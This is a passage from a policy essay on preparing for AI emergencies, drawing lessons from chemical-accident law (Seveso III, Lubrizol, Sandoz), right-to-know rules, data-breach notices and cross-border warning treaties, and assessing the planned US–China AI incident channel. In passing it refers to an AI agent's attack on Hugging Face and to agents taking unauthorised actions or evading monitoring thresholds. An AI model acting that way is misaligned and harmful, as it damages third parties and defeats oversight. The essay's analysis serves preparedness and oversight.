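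### The registers that banks keep

European financial law already produces such a map. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms in the EU since January 2025. Each firm must keep a register of its contracts for technology services and mark those that support a critical or important function. For these contracts, the standard form also covers the subcontractors the service depends on, how hard the supplier would be to replace, and whether the firm has a plan for leaving that supplier.

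National supervisors collect the registers and send them to the three European authorities for banking, insurance and financial markets. These authorities combine the registers and look for suppliers whose failure would affect many firms at once. In November 2025 they named 19 critical suppliers, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, which came under direct European oversight. No single bank could have drawn up this list, because each knows only its own contracts.

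In a 2024 trial, the European authorities tested almost 1,000 of the registers, and only 6.5 percent passed every data-quality check. Half of the rest failed fewer than five of the 116 checks, so many of the mistakes were probably minor. But a wrong company code can make one supplier look like two, which hides the kind of concentration the authorities are looking for.

DORA therefore shows that regulators can map a whole industry's dependence on its suppliers. The scheme is too new to show whether the map makes failures less harmful, and listing suppliers does not create backups for them.

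Three changes would make such a register more useful for AI. DORA's original list of service types has no separate entry for AI models, so a bank might record a customer-service product without recording the model inside it. Firms should have to name the model and its developer. They should also have to report how long they could work without the model and when they last tried doing so. Finally, collecting the register yearly is too slow for AI, since a supplier can switch models in an afternoon. Suppliers should have to tell customers when they switch, and customers should update the register within days if the service is critical.

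A dependency register is less useful against an attack. OpenAI used Hugging Face, but Hugging Face did not rely on OpenAI's models in any way that a register would have flagged as a danger. A developer's list of suppliers might therefore be a better starting point than its list of customers for predicting where its agents could go.

### Who could keep a map for AI

Developers and operators, such as hospitals, each have only part of the information needed for the map. Developers also have a commercial reason to keep their customer lists private. Cloud companies know which customers rent their computers but may not know what the customers use them for.

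*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) proposes a public authority that would collect plans from developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies. Each would state in advance what it would do in particular scenarios, what would trigger the action and what resources it had set aside. The authority would look for gaps and conflicting plans. The scenarios could be widely available while access to the plans stayed restricted.

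This registry would record intended responses rather than dependence, but the two would work well together. If a developer planned to suspend a model within an hour and a hospital had planned on a day's notice, the authority could point out the conflict before either plan was needed. Persuading companies to take part would be difficult. Mengesha argues that the benefits of such preparation are spread across society while the costs fall on individual firms, and suggests rewards, such as access to public computing power, and bonds that a company would lose if it failed to act as promised. Those might work for developers, but a public hospital already short of staff would probably need money and a simple form.

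The most workable arrangement would follow DORA and build on existing regulators. Hospitals would report to the health regulator and water companies to the water regulator, using the same codes for models and developers. One central body would combine the reports. In the EU this could be the AI Office, which already deals with the developers of the largest models but would need new powers to collect information from hospitals. In the United States, no agency is an obvious choice.

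A complete map would also help an attacker, because it would show which model's failure would do the most damage. The central body should hold only what it needs to find concentrations and warn people, and could publish totals without naming individual hospitals. When a developer calls to report a failing model, even at night, the duty officer should be able to find the affected hospitals within minutes, and a phone number for someone at each who can switch to the backup.

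## Informing the public before an accident

People who live near a chemical plant need to know what its siren means before it sounds. Article 14 of the Seveso III Directive requires governments to ensure that people near hazardous sites receive this information in advance, and Annex V lists what it must contain. Hospitals that use an AI model also need to prepare, because when the developer warns them that the model is failing, they can switch to a backup only if staff have already set one up.

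### What residents should receive

Anyone must be able to find basic information about any establishment at any time, including online. People likely to be affected by a major accident at an upper-tier establishment must also receive clear instructions at least every five years, without having to ask for them. Nearby schools, hospitals and other public buildings must receive them too. The table summarises Article 14 and the headings in Annex V of the European Union directive.

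| | Every establishment | Upper-tier establishments also |
|---|---|---|
| Permanently available | Operator's name and address; confirmation that the rules apply; what the site does; its dangerous substances and their main dangers; how people will be warned and what to do; date of the last inspection; where to learn more | Main accident scenarios, their effects and the controls; confirmation that the operator must prepare with the emergency services; relevant parts of the external plan; whether an accident could cross a border |
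| Sent without request | – | Safety measures and what to do in an accident, with the information above |
| On request | – | The safety report and the inventory of substances, without confidential parts |

The most useful feature of this design is that it pairs a description of the hazard with an instruction. Suppose a leaflet says that a nearby store holds ammonia, a toxic gas, and that a siren means people should go indoors, shut the windows and turn on the radio. A resident who knew only about the gas might run for the car, much as people ran at Bhopal, and one who knew only the instruction might ignore it if there was nothing to see.

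The external emergency plan must also provide for telling the public what to do. But the Joint Research Centre's *Information to the public and Major Accident Hazards*, a discussion paper for inspectors, points out that the directive does not explicitly link this part of the plan to the leaflet. A leaflet could therefore list a radio station that the emergency services no longer use. The paper also notes that nobody has to tell residents when an authority decides that a site needs no external plan, so residents may assume that one exists.

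According to *Good Practice Report* (Struckl and Wood, 2024), informing the public should give people access to information about the risks, enable them to take part in local decisions, tell them what to do in an emergency, and reassure them that the operator understands and manages the risks properly. The last aim fits badly with the others, because residents should be reassured only if the site is well run, and someone writing to reassure them may leave out the worst scenario. The report also advises telling people "only what they need to know". De Marchi and colleagues criticised the first Seveso Directive for following this principle.

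### Whether the information arrives and people remember it

Governments decide who informs the public. Among 25 countries at a 2022 workshop, the operator published the information alone in eight and with an authority in six. Authorities published it themselves in the other eleven.

European figures on this duty have improved more steadily than those on testing emergency plans. In 2012–2014, 81 percent of upper-tier sites had actively provided safety information, according to Amec Foster Wheeler's *Analysis and summary of Member States' reports* (2017), a consultants' report for the European Commission. The Commission gives 91 percent for the next period and 96 percent for 2022, which would leave about 190 upper-tier sites that had not done so. The permanent information was also available for 96 percent of all establishments. The record is probably better partly because putting up a web page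 costs much less than holding an exercise.

A web page is also a weak way to meet the duty. Twenty-two governments told the Commission that the internet was a usual means of providing the safety instructions, while only five mentioned leaflets. Article 14 requires that people receive the instructions without having to ask, and a web page reaches only those who look for it, so some of the 96 percent may not comply. According to the Joint Research Centre's paper, a page on an operator's own site can also be hard to find for anyone who does not already know where it is. In a statement that EU Reporter reprinted, the Commission still lists public information among the directive's challenges.

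The compliance figures also measure only what the sender did. Nearly all the countries at the workshop said they did not actively check whether people had read and understood the information, and the directive does not require them to. Technical experts write most of the information. The Joint Research Centre's paper found very few examples of anybody working out who the residents were, what they needed to know and what they would find clear.

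The nuclear industry provides some evidence of how people act on such information. In 2016, French authorities sent personal letters to households within 10 kilometres of a nuclear plant, inviting them to collect free iodine tablets from a pharmacy. The tablets protect the thyroid gland after a release. About half of the households collected them. It would be optimistic to expect more than half of the households near a chemical plant to remember a leaflet from four years ago, although shutting a window takes less effort than going to a pharmacy.

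A five-year interval misses many people who move. If a tenth of households move away each year and others replace them, the share of homes whose occupants have not received the latest leaflet after t years is:

Share missed = 1 − 0.9^t

After five years this comes to 41 percent. At least one country has shortened the interval to three years, which would reduce the figure to 27 percent. Sending the leaflet to each new household with its first water bill would help more.

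Struckl and Wood suggest asking doctors and teachers to explain the risks, because people trust them. They also suggest giving neighbours of lower-tier sites the same instructions as neighbours of upper-tier ones. Both ideas are sensible, but an authority would have to ask residents to find out whether they had worked. A telephone survey of 200 randomly chosen households would estimate, to within about seven percentage points, the share who know what the siren means, and would be a better test of Article 14 than counting web pages.

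### The Lubrizol fire in Rouen

At about 2:40 a.m. on 26 September 2019, a fire broke out at Lubrizol's lubricant additives plant in Rouen, northern France. It also burned neighbouring warehouses where another company, Normandie Logistique, stored some of Lubrizol's products. The fire destroyed about 9,500 tonnes of material. Nobody died, but the smoke plume stretched about 22 kilometres, and soot fell on farms far outside the city.

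The prefect, who represents the national government in the area, did not sound the sirens until shortly before eight. He explained that sirens in the middle of the night might have brought people out into the smoke. This was a reasonable worry if residents did not know that the siren meant they should stay indoors. But because Lubrizol's plant was an upper-tier establishment, its neighbours were already supposed to know what the siren meant.

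Officials then told people that the smoke was not acutely toxic, but also that they should not touch the soot or eat vegetables from their gardens. Many residents thought this was contradictory, though both statements may have been right, since breathing smoke for a morning is different from eating contaminated food for weeks. The authorities published the list of products that had burned at Lubrizol only on 1 October, five days after the fire. A French Senate inquiry in 2020 criticised the official communication and the public's poor knowledge of industrial risks.

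Annex V requires the names or hazard classes of the relevant dangerous substances, so it would not have produced that list. This information is enough for an ammonia store but tells people little about the smoke from a warehouse full of different products. Normandie Logistique did not count as a Seveso site. In September 2020 the French government required hazardous sites to keep a current inventory of what they store, including a plain-language version that officials can give to the public.

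AI developers could similarly keep a current, plain-language list of the kinds of systems and data their agents can use. After an incident with an agent, people will want to know what it could reach and whether that included their own records. With the list, a developer could answer the first question within hours.

### The American right to know

The Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act opened companies' chemical inventories to the public. It also created the Toxics Release Inventory, in which factories report every year how much of each listed chemical they have released. The federal government publishes the figures by factory and company.

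*Pollution as News* (Hamilton, 1995) found that companies in this inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in market value on the day in June 1989 when the first figures came out. *Information as Regulation* (Konar and Cohen, 1997) found that the companies whose shares fell furthest later cut their emissions more than others in their industries. Total reported releases fell by nearly half over the inventory's first decade.

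Part of that fall was not a real reduction in pollution. Companies do not have to report a chemical if they use less than a threshold amount. Bennear (2008), in *What do we really know?*, estimated that factories dropping below the threshold could account for up to 40 percent of the apparent decline in Massachusetts. Scott de Marchi and James Hamilton (2006) compared companies' reports with readings from air monitors and found that the monitors did not show the large reductions in lead and nitric acid that companies had reported. Other regulations also became stricter over the same years. The inventory probably did reduce pollution, but by much less than half.

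The pressure seems to have come mostly from investors, journalists and embarrassed managers. Bui and Mayer (2003) found that the figures had no significant effect on house prices in Massachusetts, which suggests that home buyers were not using them.

Sending information directly to customers can also change what a company does. From the late 1990s, larger American water suppliers had to mail their customers an annual report on water quality. Bennear and Olmstead (2008), in *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"*, found that this requirement reduced violations of drinking-water standards in Massachusetts by 30 to 44 percent. Customers can do little about last year's test results, so the most likely explanation is that managers did not want to mail bad news to every home they supplied.

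These studies suggest that disclosure can put pressure on companies. They provide much less evidence about whether it helps people prepare for accidents, since the Toxics Release Inventory mainly covers routine pollution. In West, Texas, the company had disclosed its ammonium nitrate, but the firefighters still did not know when to retreat.

### Secrecy and security

Article 22 of Seveso III lets an authority withhold information for reasons set out in the EU directive on access to environmental information, including public security and commercial confidentiality. If an operator asks to keep parts of its safety report secret and the authority agrees, the operator must supply an amended version for the public. The Joint Research Centre's paper calls keeping two versions onerous, and warns that a carelessly prepared public version may reveal sensitive information or leave out so much that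 nobody can follow it. It also notes that the person most interested in an online safety report may be a criminal on the other side of the world. At least one country has put none of the Annex V information online, for security reasons.

The United States has argued for more than twenty-five years about whether to publish this information. In 1999 security agencies warned that putting the worst-case scenarios from companies' risk management plans on the internet would help terrorists choose targets, and Congress passed an act restricting their publication. EPA's *Federal Reading Rooms for Risk Management Plans (RMP)* explains that people can still read the scenarios in government reading rooms. Under the rules that followed the act, visitors may take notes but not make copies. They may see the scenarios for ten facilities a month, plus any in the planning district where they live or work.

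EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) describes how the agency has since changed its position on facilities' separate duty to answer the public's requests for hazard information.

| Year | What EPA did | Its main reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Let anyone request specified hazard information from a facility, which had 45 days to reply | Residents and first responders need it to protect themselves |
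| 2019 | Repealed this, but kept a duty to hold a public meeting after an accident | Easier access to combined information could help terrorists |
| 2024 | Restored the duty for people who live, work or spend significant time within six miles | Studies had found that disclosure did not contribute to attacks |
| 2026 | Proposed to change the duty again | Less burden on companies, and site security |

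*View Rule*, the proposal's entry in the federal regulatory agenda, describes the aim as balancing long-term public access against security. In August, the law firm Spencer Fane expected a final rule later in the year (*EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations*, 2026). Facilities did not have to comply with the 2024 disclosure duty until May 2027, so EPA could weaken it before anyone had made a request.

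EPA has also removed information it used to publish. In March 2024 it launched an online tool that showed the public which regulated facilities were near them, according to the Coalition to Prevent Chemical Disasters' *Coalition calls for reinstatement of public data tool* (2025). The agency took the tool down in April 2025. EHN's *EPA removes public access to chemical plant hazard data amid industry pressure* reports that the tool had covered nearly 12,000 facilities and that industry groups had asked for its removal on security grounds. EDGI (2026), a group that monitors federal environmental data, objects that people cannot comment properly on the new proposal without the tool.

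Removing the tool did little to make the information secret. The campaigners now run their own map of the facilities, according to the Environmental Protection Network's *Public Resource*. The Society of Environmental Journalists (SEJ) points to an older copy of the database that a newspaper saved. An attacker who spent weeks planning would find both in an afternoon. New residents who do not know to look for the information are the most likely to lose out.

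EPA's Vulnerable Zone Indicator System is a better compromise. EPA says it can help people find out whether an accident at one of these facilities could affect their area. A resident gets an answer about one place without anyone having to publish the full list of worst-case scenarios.

The same approach would suit AI. Some information would help an attacker, such as where a developer keeps its model weights and how it guards them, exactly what triggers its monitoring, unfixed weaknesses, or a complete map of which hospitals depend on which model. Ordinary people do not need any of this. For example, knowing whether a monitor reacts after three suspicious actions or thirty would change how an attacker behaves, but not how a customer does.

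Other information is harmless or is useful only if it is public, such as what a product can do on a customer's behalf, how to disconnect it, and how the company will warn people. It is harder to decide what to publish about dangerous capabilities. Criminals would learn little from a general statement that a model can help with cyberattacks, but the detailed test results might save them time. Some information should also be kept secret only temporarily. For example, a company has good reason to hide a weakness it hasn't repaired, but much less reason a year after the repair.

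### What AI developers have to publish

California's SB 53 has the most detailed public disclosure duties for frontier developers in the United States. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what safeguards they then apply, and how they would respond to a critical safety incident. They must review the framework every year and publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification.

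Frontier developers must also publish a transparency report for each new model by the time they release it. Large developers must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. Smaller frontier developers need only describe basics such as the model's intended uses and the languages it supports. From 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to publish safety frameworks as well.

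Under SB 53, companies may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe the kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. This is a good rule because readers at least learn that something is missing, and an investigator can later check whether the stated reason was genuine.

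By contrast, the act exempts incident reports and the summaries of risks from internal use from California's public-records law. Legislators reasoned that publishing them could threaten public safety or compromise the response. That is sound during an incident, but the exemption has no end date. From January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature and the governor an annual report with anonymised, combined information about incidents. There are so few frontier developers that a useful description might identify the company, so officials may decide to write very little.

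SB 53 does not require anyone to notify people whom an incident has harmed or could harm. Its closest provision requires each transparency report to include a way for people to contact the developer. Members of the public can report an incident to the state, but only if they already know about it.

European law is even more focused on regulators. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to prepare technical documentation for the authorities and for companies that build on their models. The main thing developers must give the public is a summary of the material used in training. Developers that have signed the Code of Practice publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

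### How good the disclosures are

Before these laws, developers voluntarily published much of this information in system cards, which describe a model's tests and safeguards and can run to more than a hundred pages. The cards' timing and coverage were uneven. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but didn't publish a model card for it until some weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model.

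The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose about their models. The average was 37 in October 2023 and 58 in May 2024. It fell to about 41 in December 2025, which leaves a great deal undisclosed. The drop does not prove that companies became more secretive, because the researchers changed the questions and included different companies in that edition.

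SB 53 took effect only in January 2026, too recently for thorough studies of compliance, but an early dispute shows how the law might work. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that the company's own framework required. OpenAI disagreed and said the framework's wording was ambiguous. The Midas Project could make the complaint only because the framework was public.

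The Toxics Release Inventory was effective because it gave outsiders a number they could compare, and AI disclosure has no equivalent. A journalist can rank factories by pounds of lead, but each AI developer defines its own danger thresholds and describes its own tests, so a more careful developer could look worse than a less careful one. Legislators could require developers to report a few standard figures. A good one would be the time between an agent's first unauthorised action and the company noticing it, because a company can improve that figure by monitoring its agents more closely.

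Even much better reports would mainly serve experts. A researcher can find a gap in a framework, an investor can sell shares, and a bank can choose another supplier, but a patient whose hospital uses the model cannot act on a summary of its biological risk tests. Annex V addresses this by requiring the document that describes the hazard to also explain how people will be warned and what they should do. No AI law yet requires the equivalent.

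### Data-breach notices

Data breach laws already require companies to inform people they could have harmed, wherever those people live. The duty arises because the company holds their data. California passed the first such law in 2002, and by 2018 every American state had one. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a company normally has 72 hours to tell the regulator about a breach. It must also tell the people affected, without undue delay, if the breach is likely to put them at high risk.

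A California breach notice has fixed headings, including "What Happened", "What We Are Doing" and "What You Can Do". Like Annex V, it pairs information about the hazard with instructions, although the notice arrives after the event.

Some evidence suggests that these notices help. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) compared American states as they adopted the laws and found that the laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by about 6 percent on average. Part of this modest effect may come from companies taking more care. But when Zou and colleagues (2019) tested 161 notices with standard readability measures, 97 percent were difficult or fairly difficult to read.

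People do respond when the notice makes responding easy. In a RAND survey by Ablon and colleagues (2016), 62 percent of people who had received a breach notice said they had accepted free credit monitoring. As with the iodine tablets, the company or authority had left people little to do. An AI company could offer a single switch in the customer's account that disconnects the assistant from email, payments and all other services.

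Data-breach law also provides for warning people whom a supplier does not know. In Europe, a company that handles data for a hospital must tell the hospital about a breach, and the hospital must then tell its patients if the risk to them is high. An AI law could similarly require a developer whose model failed or behaved dangerously to tell the hospital using it, and require the hospital to contact the patients concerned. Neither would have to share its customer list with the other.

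The chain could also work before an accident. A hospital that uses AI to schedule dialysis could add a line to its appointment letters explaining what to do if the booking system fails. If every business that uses AI had to give such notices, people would soon stop reading them, so the duty should apply only where a failure could seriously hurt someone and that person could do something about it.

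### An illustrative AI notice

The illustrative notice below applies the headings of Annex V to an AI assistant offered in Europe. The company, its product and all other details are invented. The last column shows how well a developer could fill in each heading today.

| Annex V heading | Text of the notice | Can a developer fill it in? |
|---|---|---|
| Operator and address | Example AI, 1 Sample Street, Dublin. Emergency line open day and night. | Yes |
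| Confirmation that the rules apply | We have notified the European Commission that our model may pose systemic risk. | Yes |
| What the operator does | We run an assistant that can read your email, make bookings and, if you allow it, make payments. Other companies build our model into their services. | Yes |
| What is dangerous, in simple terms | The assistant may take actions you did not ask for. Our model could help criminals attack computer systems if its safeguards failed. | Partly: no standard hazard classes exist |
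| How we will warn you, and what to do | We will send an email and a text message without links. Turn off the assistant in your account settings, check recent payments, and ring your bank on the number on your card. | Partly: works for customers only |
| Last official inspection | | No |
| Where to learn more | Our safety framework is on our website. You can also ask us by telephone. | Yes |
| Main accident scenarios, effects and controls | Unauthorised payments; loss of service at a clinic or bank that uses our model; an attack on other companies by our agents. We monitor our agents and can suspend them. | Partly: no agreed scenarios or estimates |
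| Duty to prepare with the emergency services | | No |
| Information from the external emergency plan | | No |
| Possible effects in other countries | Yes. People use our assistant in most countries. | Yes |

The company could fill in eight of the eleven headings, at least partly, and the notice would fit on one sheet of paper. A customer would learn more from it about how to react to a rogue payment than from a hundred-page system card.

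The first empty heading is the inspection date. Authorities inspected an average of 65 percent of the EU's upper-tier chemical sites at least once a year between 2019 and 2022, and visited the rest on a schedule based on their hazards. The AI Office can investigate a developer, but it has no duty to visit one regularly. A developer could usefully write that an outside evaluator had tested its model in March, but the notice should not suggest that this was an official inspection.

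The other two empty headings depend on emergency planning. Neither SB 53 nor the AI Act requires a developer to prepare with the emergency services, and no public authority appears to have published an external plan that the company could quote. A government would have to produce one before the company could fill these headings, but even a short AI annex to the government's general emergency plan would give the company something to print.

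The partly filled heading on what to do is more troubling because it leaves out people with no connection to the company. Nobody yet has a useful instruction for them if control of an AI system is lost. The notice could name the official channel that would carry instructions if a particular service failed, and state that they need to do nothing else beforehand, which is better than inventing advice.

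## Emergencies that cross borders

A developer can tell customers in a public notice that its AI may affect people in other countries, but the authorities in those countries also need a warning when something goes wrong. Governments already have treaties for sending such warnings about chemical spills, nuclear accidents and infectious diseases, but for AI they have mostly announced intentions.

### Chemical sites near a border

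Article 14 of the European Union's Seveso III directive requires a country to inform its neighbours about any upper-tier establishment where a major accident could affect them. The neighbours must receive enough information to apply their own rules on emergency plans, land use and public information. A German town across the river from a French chlorine plant should therefore have a German plan and German instructions, so that residents do not have to rely on understanding French warning signals.

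Article 14 also requires a country that exempts a site near its border from having an external plan to send its neighbour the decision and its reasons. This is a useful check, because officials may worry less about people who live under another government. But the article does not define how close to the border a site must be.

Governments negotiated the Convention on the Transboundary Effects of Industrial Accidents through the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) and adopted it in 1992. It has about forty parties, including the European Union. It covers a site if the site holds enough of a dangerous substance, at thresholds close to those for Seveso's upper tier, and could cause harm in another country. For fires, explosions and toxic gas, guidelines treat the second condition as met if the site is within 15 kilometres of the border.

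Water carries pollution much further than air does, so for substances that could poison a river, the guidelines cover sites in the catchment of any river that crosses or forms a border. The host country decides which of these sites count. It considers whether the river has an alarm system and how far the site is from the border, with about two days' flow as a guide. In a river moving at one metre per second, that is 173 kilometres, more than eleven times the distance for gas.

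The host country must tell the neighbouring country about each site the rules cover and how an accident there could affect the neighbour. The neighbour can then ask for consultations, and its residents must have the same chance to comment as the host's residents. If the two governments disagree about whether the rules cover a site, either can ask a commission of experts for a non-binding opinion.

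Countries use a separate channel to warn each other of actual accidents. Each party names a contact point that others can reach at any hour, and must warn affected countries without delay if an accident has happened or is imminent. UNECE's notification system provides standard forms for the early warning, later details and requests for help. Countries also test whether the contact points answer.

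### The Sandoz spill

Shortly after midnight on 1 November 1986, a warehouse belonging to the chemical company Sandoz caught fire at Schweizerhalle, near Basel in Switzerland. The building held about 1,350 tonnes of chemicals, mostly pesticides. Water from the fire hoses washed up to 30 tonnes of them into the Rhine. A dye turned the river red, and most of its eels died for about 400 kilometres downstream. Waterworks in Germany and the Netherlands closed their intakes.

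Switzerland and the countries downstream already had a joint commission for protecting the Rhine, but the formal alarm to those countries came late, by most accounts more than a day after the fire began. The delay mattered more for downstream places nearer the fire. At one metre per second, the river would carry the chemicals to Strasbourg in about a day and a half and to the Dutch border in about eight days. A 24-hour delay would use up nearly two-thirds of Strasbourg's warning time but only an eighth of the Netherlands'.

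German monitoring after the fire also found atrazine, a weedkiller that had not come from the warehouse. Another Basel company, Ciba-Geigy, then admitted spilling some the day before the fire. Without measurements downstream, people outside the company might not have found out about the spill.

The Rhine countries improved their alarm plan after Sandoz. A chain of warning centres now runs from Switzerland to the Netherlands, and a computer model predicts when pollution will pass each place. A centre that finds pollution of unknown origin can ask the others to look for the source by sending a search report. AI needs a similar system, because in July 2026 Hugging Face had no standard way to ask every developer whether the agent in its systems was theirs.

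The UNECE convention, which came six years after the fire, could not be copied in full for AI because its distances are based on how wind and water spread chemicals. Its round-the-clock contact points and advance exchange of information would be much easier to copy.

### Nuclear accidents

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded at 1:23 a.m. on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government told no other country. On the morning of 28 April, radiation alarms went off at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden, about 1,100 kilometres away, and staff at first suspected a leak at their own plant. Swedish officials worked out that the radiation had come from the east and asked Moscow about it. The Soviet news agency announced the accident at nine that evening, nearly 68 hours after the explosion.

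Governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident five months after the Chernobyl explosion, and it took effect a month later. A country must give notice if an accident has released, or is likely to release, radioactive material that may cross a border in amounts that matter for another country's safety. The convention sets no numerical threshold, so a government that wants to delay can argue that the release is too small. The country must "forthwith" notify the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and, directly or through the agency, the countries that could be affected. The IAEA then informs other governments. The duty does not cover accidents with nuclear weapons, though the nuclear powers said they would report them voluntarily.

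The convention gives nobody the right to inspect the site and verify the notice, though the IAEA can ask questions and offer help. In practice, the best check comes from the many countries that measure radiation in the air, as Sweden did.

The convention sets no penalty for failing to report an accident. One country can take another to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, but countries may opt out of these procedures when they join. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive substance that does not occur naturally. No government admitted to a release. *Airborne concentrations and chemical considerations of radioactive ruthenium from an undeclared major nuclear release in 2017* (Masson et al., 2019) traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia has a large plant for reprocessing nuclear fuel. Russia denied that the plant was responsible.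 The levels in Europe were too low to endanger health, but the case shows that when no government reports a release, other countries can do little beyond measuring the radiation and asking for information.

AI incidents would be harder to verify than nuclear ones. An AI agent's activity may show that an attack has happened but not which country the agent's developer is in. A government that expects nobody to trace an incident has less reason to report it.

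### Infectious disease

The International Health Regulations are a better guide to harm with no natural boundary. Their current version dates from 2005 and binds almost every country in the world. Each country has a national contact point and must judge a suspicious event by four questions:

- Is its effect on public health serious?
- Is it unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
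- Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade because of it?

If any two answers are yes, the country must notify the World Health Organization (WHO). Countries must report a few diseases, including smallpox, whatever the answers. National officials have 48 hours to assess an urgent report, then 24 hours to notify WHO. That allows three days in total, which would be too slow for some AI incidents. The attack on Hugging Face, for example, lasted about two and a half days.

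WHO can act on reports from doctors, journalists or other countries without waiting for the government concerned, and can ask that government to verify them. The government must respond within 24 hours. If it refuses to cooperate, WHO may share what it knows with other countries when the danger justifies it. Of these regimes, this one deals best with a state that stays silent, although WHO still cannot fine a government or send in inspectors without its consent.

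COVID-19 tested the regulations severely, and faster notice would have helped only countries that were prepared to act on it. On 31 December 2019, WHO's office in China found a public statement from health officials in Wuhan about cases of pneumonia. WHO asked the Chinese government for information the next day and received it on 3 January, a day or so later than the rules allow. It declared an international emergency on 30 January. *COVID-19: Make it the Last Pandemic* (Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, 2021) concluded that WHO could have made the declaration about a week earlier. It also called February a lost month, in which many governments that had received the warning waited to see what would happen.

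Reporting can also hurt the country that does it. South Africa told WHO about the Omicron variant on 24 November 2021, and within days many governments had banned flights from southern Africa, against WHO's advice. If a government reported an AI incident, other countries might similarly block its companies' products. The fourth question in the health regulations makes likely trade restrictions a reason to report, but it provides no compensation for the country that reports.

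In 2024, governments agreed amendments to the International Health Regulations that added a higher level of alert for pandemics. The United States rejected the amendments in 2025 and left WHO in January 2026. A universal system for AI emergencies would face the same difficulty, and the United States, which has the most frontier developers, would be the country most likely to stay out.

### The US–China incident channel

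In May 2026, after President Trump visited Beijing, China confirmed that it would hold formal talks on AI with the United States, according to the South China Morning Post (2026). Vice-Premier He Lifeng and the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, led the first session in September, the United Daily News of Taiwan reports. After a summit in Washington later that month, both governments announced a communication channel for AI incidents.

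ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the U.S. and Chinese announcements. They are almost identical, except that the White House uses "SI", for super intelligence, where China uses "AI". Both leave out more important details. The Greek technology magazine InfoCom noted that the White House gave no starting date and did not specify which incidents would justify using the channel or what information each side would share.

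In *What will the November US–China AI dialogue discuss?*, Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to Chinese state television, said the two countries still needed to agree on which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what would happen if one of them did not report. The health regulations have detailed rules on all but the last of these.

By November the channel was still an aim. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that, before the two presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent hoped to set up a direct way for the two countries to alert each other. The meeting produced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, though the Chinese account promised more cooperation on AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports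 that Bessent told CNBC the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions. Such an agreement could prevent some emergencies, but it does not provide a way to report one. The United Daily News gave 27 November as the date of the next dialogue. As of 26 November, neither government appears to have announced that the channel was working.

Its most likely use is to prevent an accident from looking like an attack. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes Christopher LaRoche, a researcher who imagines AI agents getting into sensitive infrastructure in the US or China. He thinks it is unclear how the other country's government would show that it had not ordered the intrusion.

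In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo says the American and Chinese governments would each first need domestic rules requiring AI companies to report serious incidents to them, and would then need a shared threshold for telling each other. He suggests that a likely trigger is an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's trigger would give earlier warning but produce far more calls, so the two sides might reserve the urgent line for unauthorised access to agreed kinds of infrastructure and report the rest in writing.

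The people at each end matter as much as the trigger. Each end needs both technical experts and diplomats, because an expert who understands the incident might have no authority to say that it was an accident, and a diplomat with that authority might be unable to answer questions about it. For AI talks in Geneva in May 2024, the United States sent mainly technical experts, while China's team included political and foreign-policy officials, according to Brookings.

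A channel is also useless if one side does not answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call with China's defence minister. China declined, although the two militaries had agreed on a telephone link fifteen years earlier. Moscow and Washington have kept their hotline working since 1963 partly by sending test messages every hour. A weekly test of the AI channel would take little effort, and a missed reply would be an early sign that something was wrong.

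### Other arrangements and proposals

Several governments have AI institutes that test frontier models. In November 2024, ten founding members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union and Kenya, launched an international network of these institutes. China was not among them. The Future Society notes that the network has since changed its name from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its work is mostly about how to test models. Its members know one another and could help to interpret an incident, but no member has a duty to warn the others, and most of the institutes cannot give orders to developers.

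The European Union has more tools it could use. Besides the incident reports that developers must send to the AI Office, it has NIS2, a cybersecurity law for important services such as hospitals and power companies. These services must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident and indicate whether it could affect other countries. If it does, the national authority must tell the other member states concerned. These warnings work even if nobody knows that an AI system is responsible, but only after the victim has noticed the incident. Many member states also put the law into effect late.

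In 2024, the United Nations opened a global directory of government contacts for cyber incidents, and more than a hundred countries have joined. A government can use it to find a contact in another country, but it does not require governments to contact each other.

| Arrangement | Status in late November 2026 | What it offers in an AI emergency |
|---|---|---|
| US–China incident channel | Announced | No published trigger, deadline or contact point |
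| Network of AI institutes | Operating | Technical advice, with no duty to warn |
| EU reporting by AI developers | Operating | Notice to the AI Office |
| EU cybersecurity reporting | Operating, though unevenly | Notice between member states, starting from the victim |
| UN directory of cyber contacts | Operating | A name and number in another government |
| Global coordinator | Proposed | One place to send and receive alerts |
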